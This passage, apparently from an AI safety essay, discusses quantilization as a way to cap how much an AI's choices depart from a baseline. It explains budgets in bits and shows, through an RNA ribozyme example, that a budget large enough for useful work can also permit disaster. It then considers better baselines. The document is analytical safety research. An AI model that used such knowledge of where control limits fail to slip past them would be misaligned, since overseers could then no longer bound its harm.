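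One could instead set a single budget for the whole task by quantilizing over complete plans. The factor then stays at 1/q for a task of any length, but each step can improve only slightly on the baseline. For example, a budget of 3.3 bits spread evenly over 100 decisions makes the preferred choice only 2.3% more likely each time.

### When useful work needs more bits than harm

A budget in bits works well only if harmful outcomes are harder to reach than useful ones. Suppose a system designs RNA molecules and its baseline is a random sequence. Ribozymes such as the hammerhead take about 40 bits to find. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million probability under the baseline, causing it for certain takes only about 20 bits. Any max-divergence budget that lets the system find the ribozyme reliably therefore also lets it cause the disaster every time.

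*When to use quantilization* lists conditions for a quantilizer to be useful, one of which is that performing better than a human by some small factor 1/q is enough. This may be true of routine work, but people hope superintelligent AI will do things no human knows how to do. Marklund and colleagues likewise acknowledge that limiting a system's capability limits the value it can produce. They suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works, instead of fixing its objective in advance.

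A better baseline can reduce the conflict. If skilled chemists propose a useful molecule one time in 1,000, finding one takes about 10 bits instead of 40. A system limited to 10 bits could find it reliably, while the risk of the one-in-a-million disaster would rise to at most about one in 1,000. But this bound holds only if the disaster is no more common among the chemists' proposals than among random sequences, and chemists who can design a useful molecule may also be more likely to design a toxic one.
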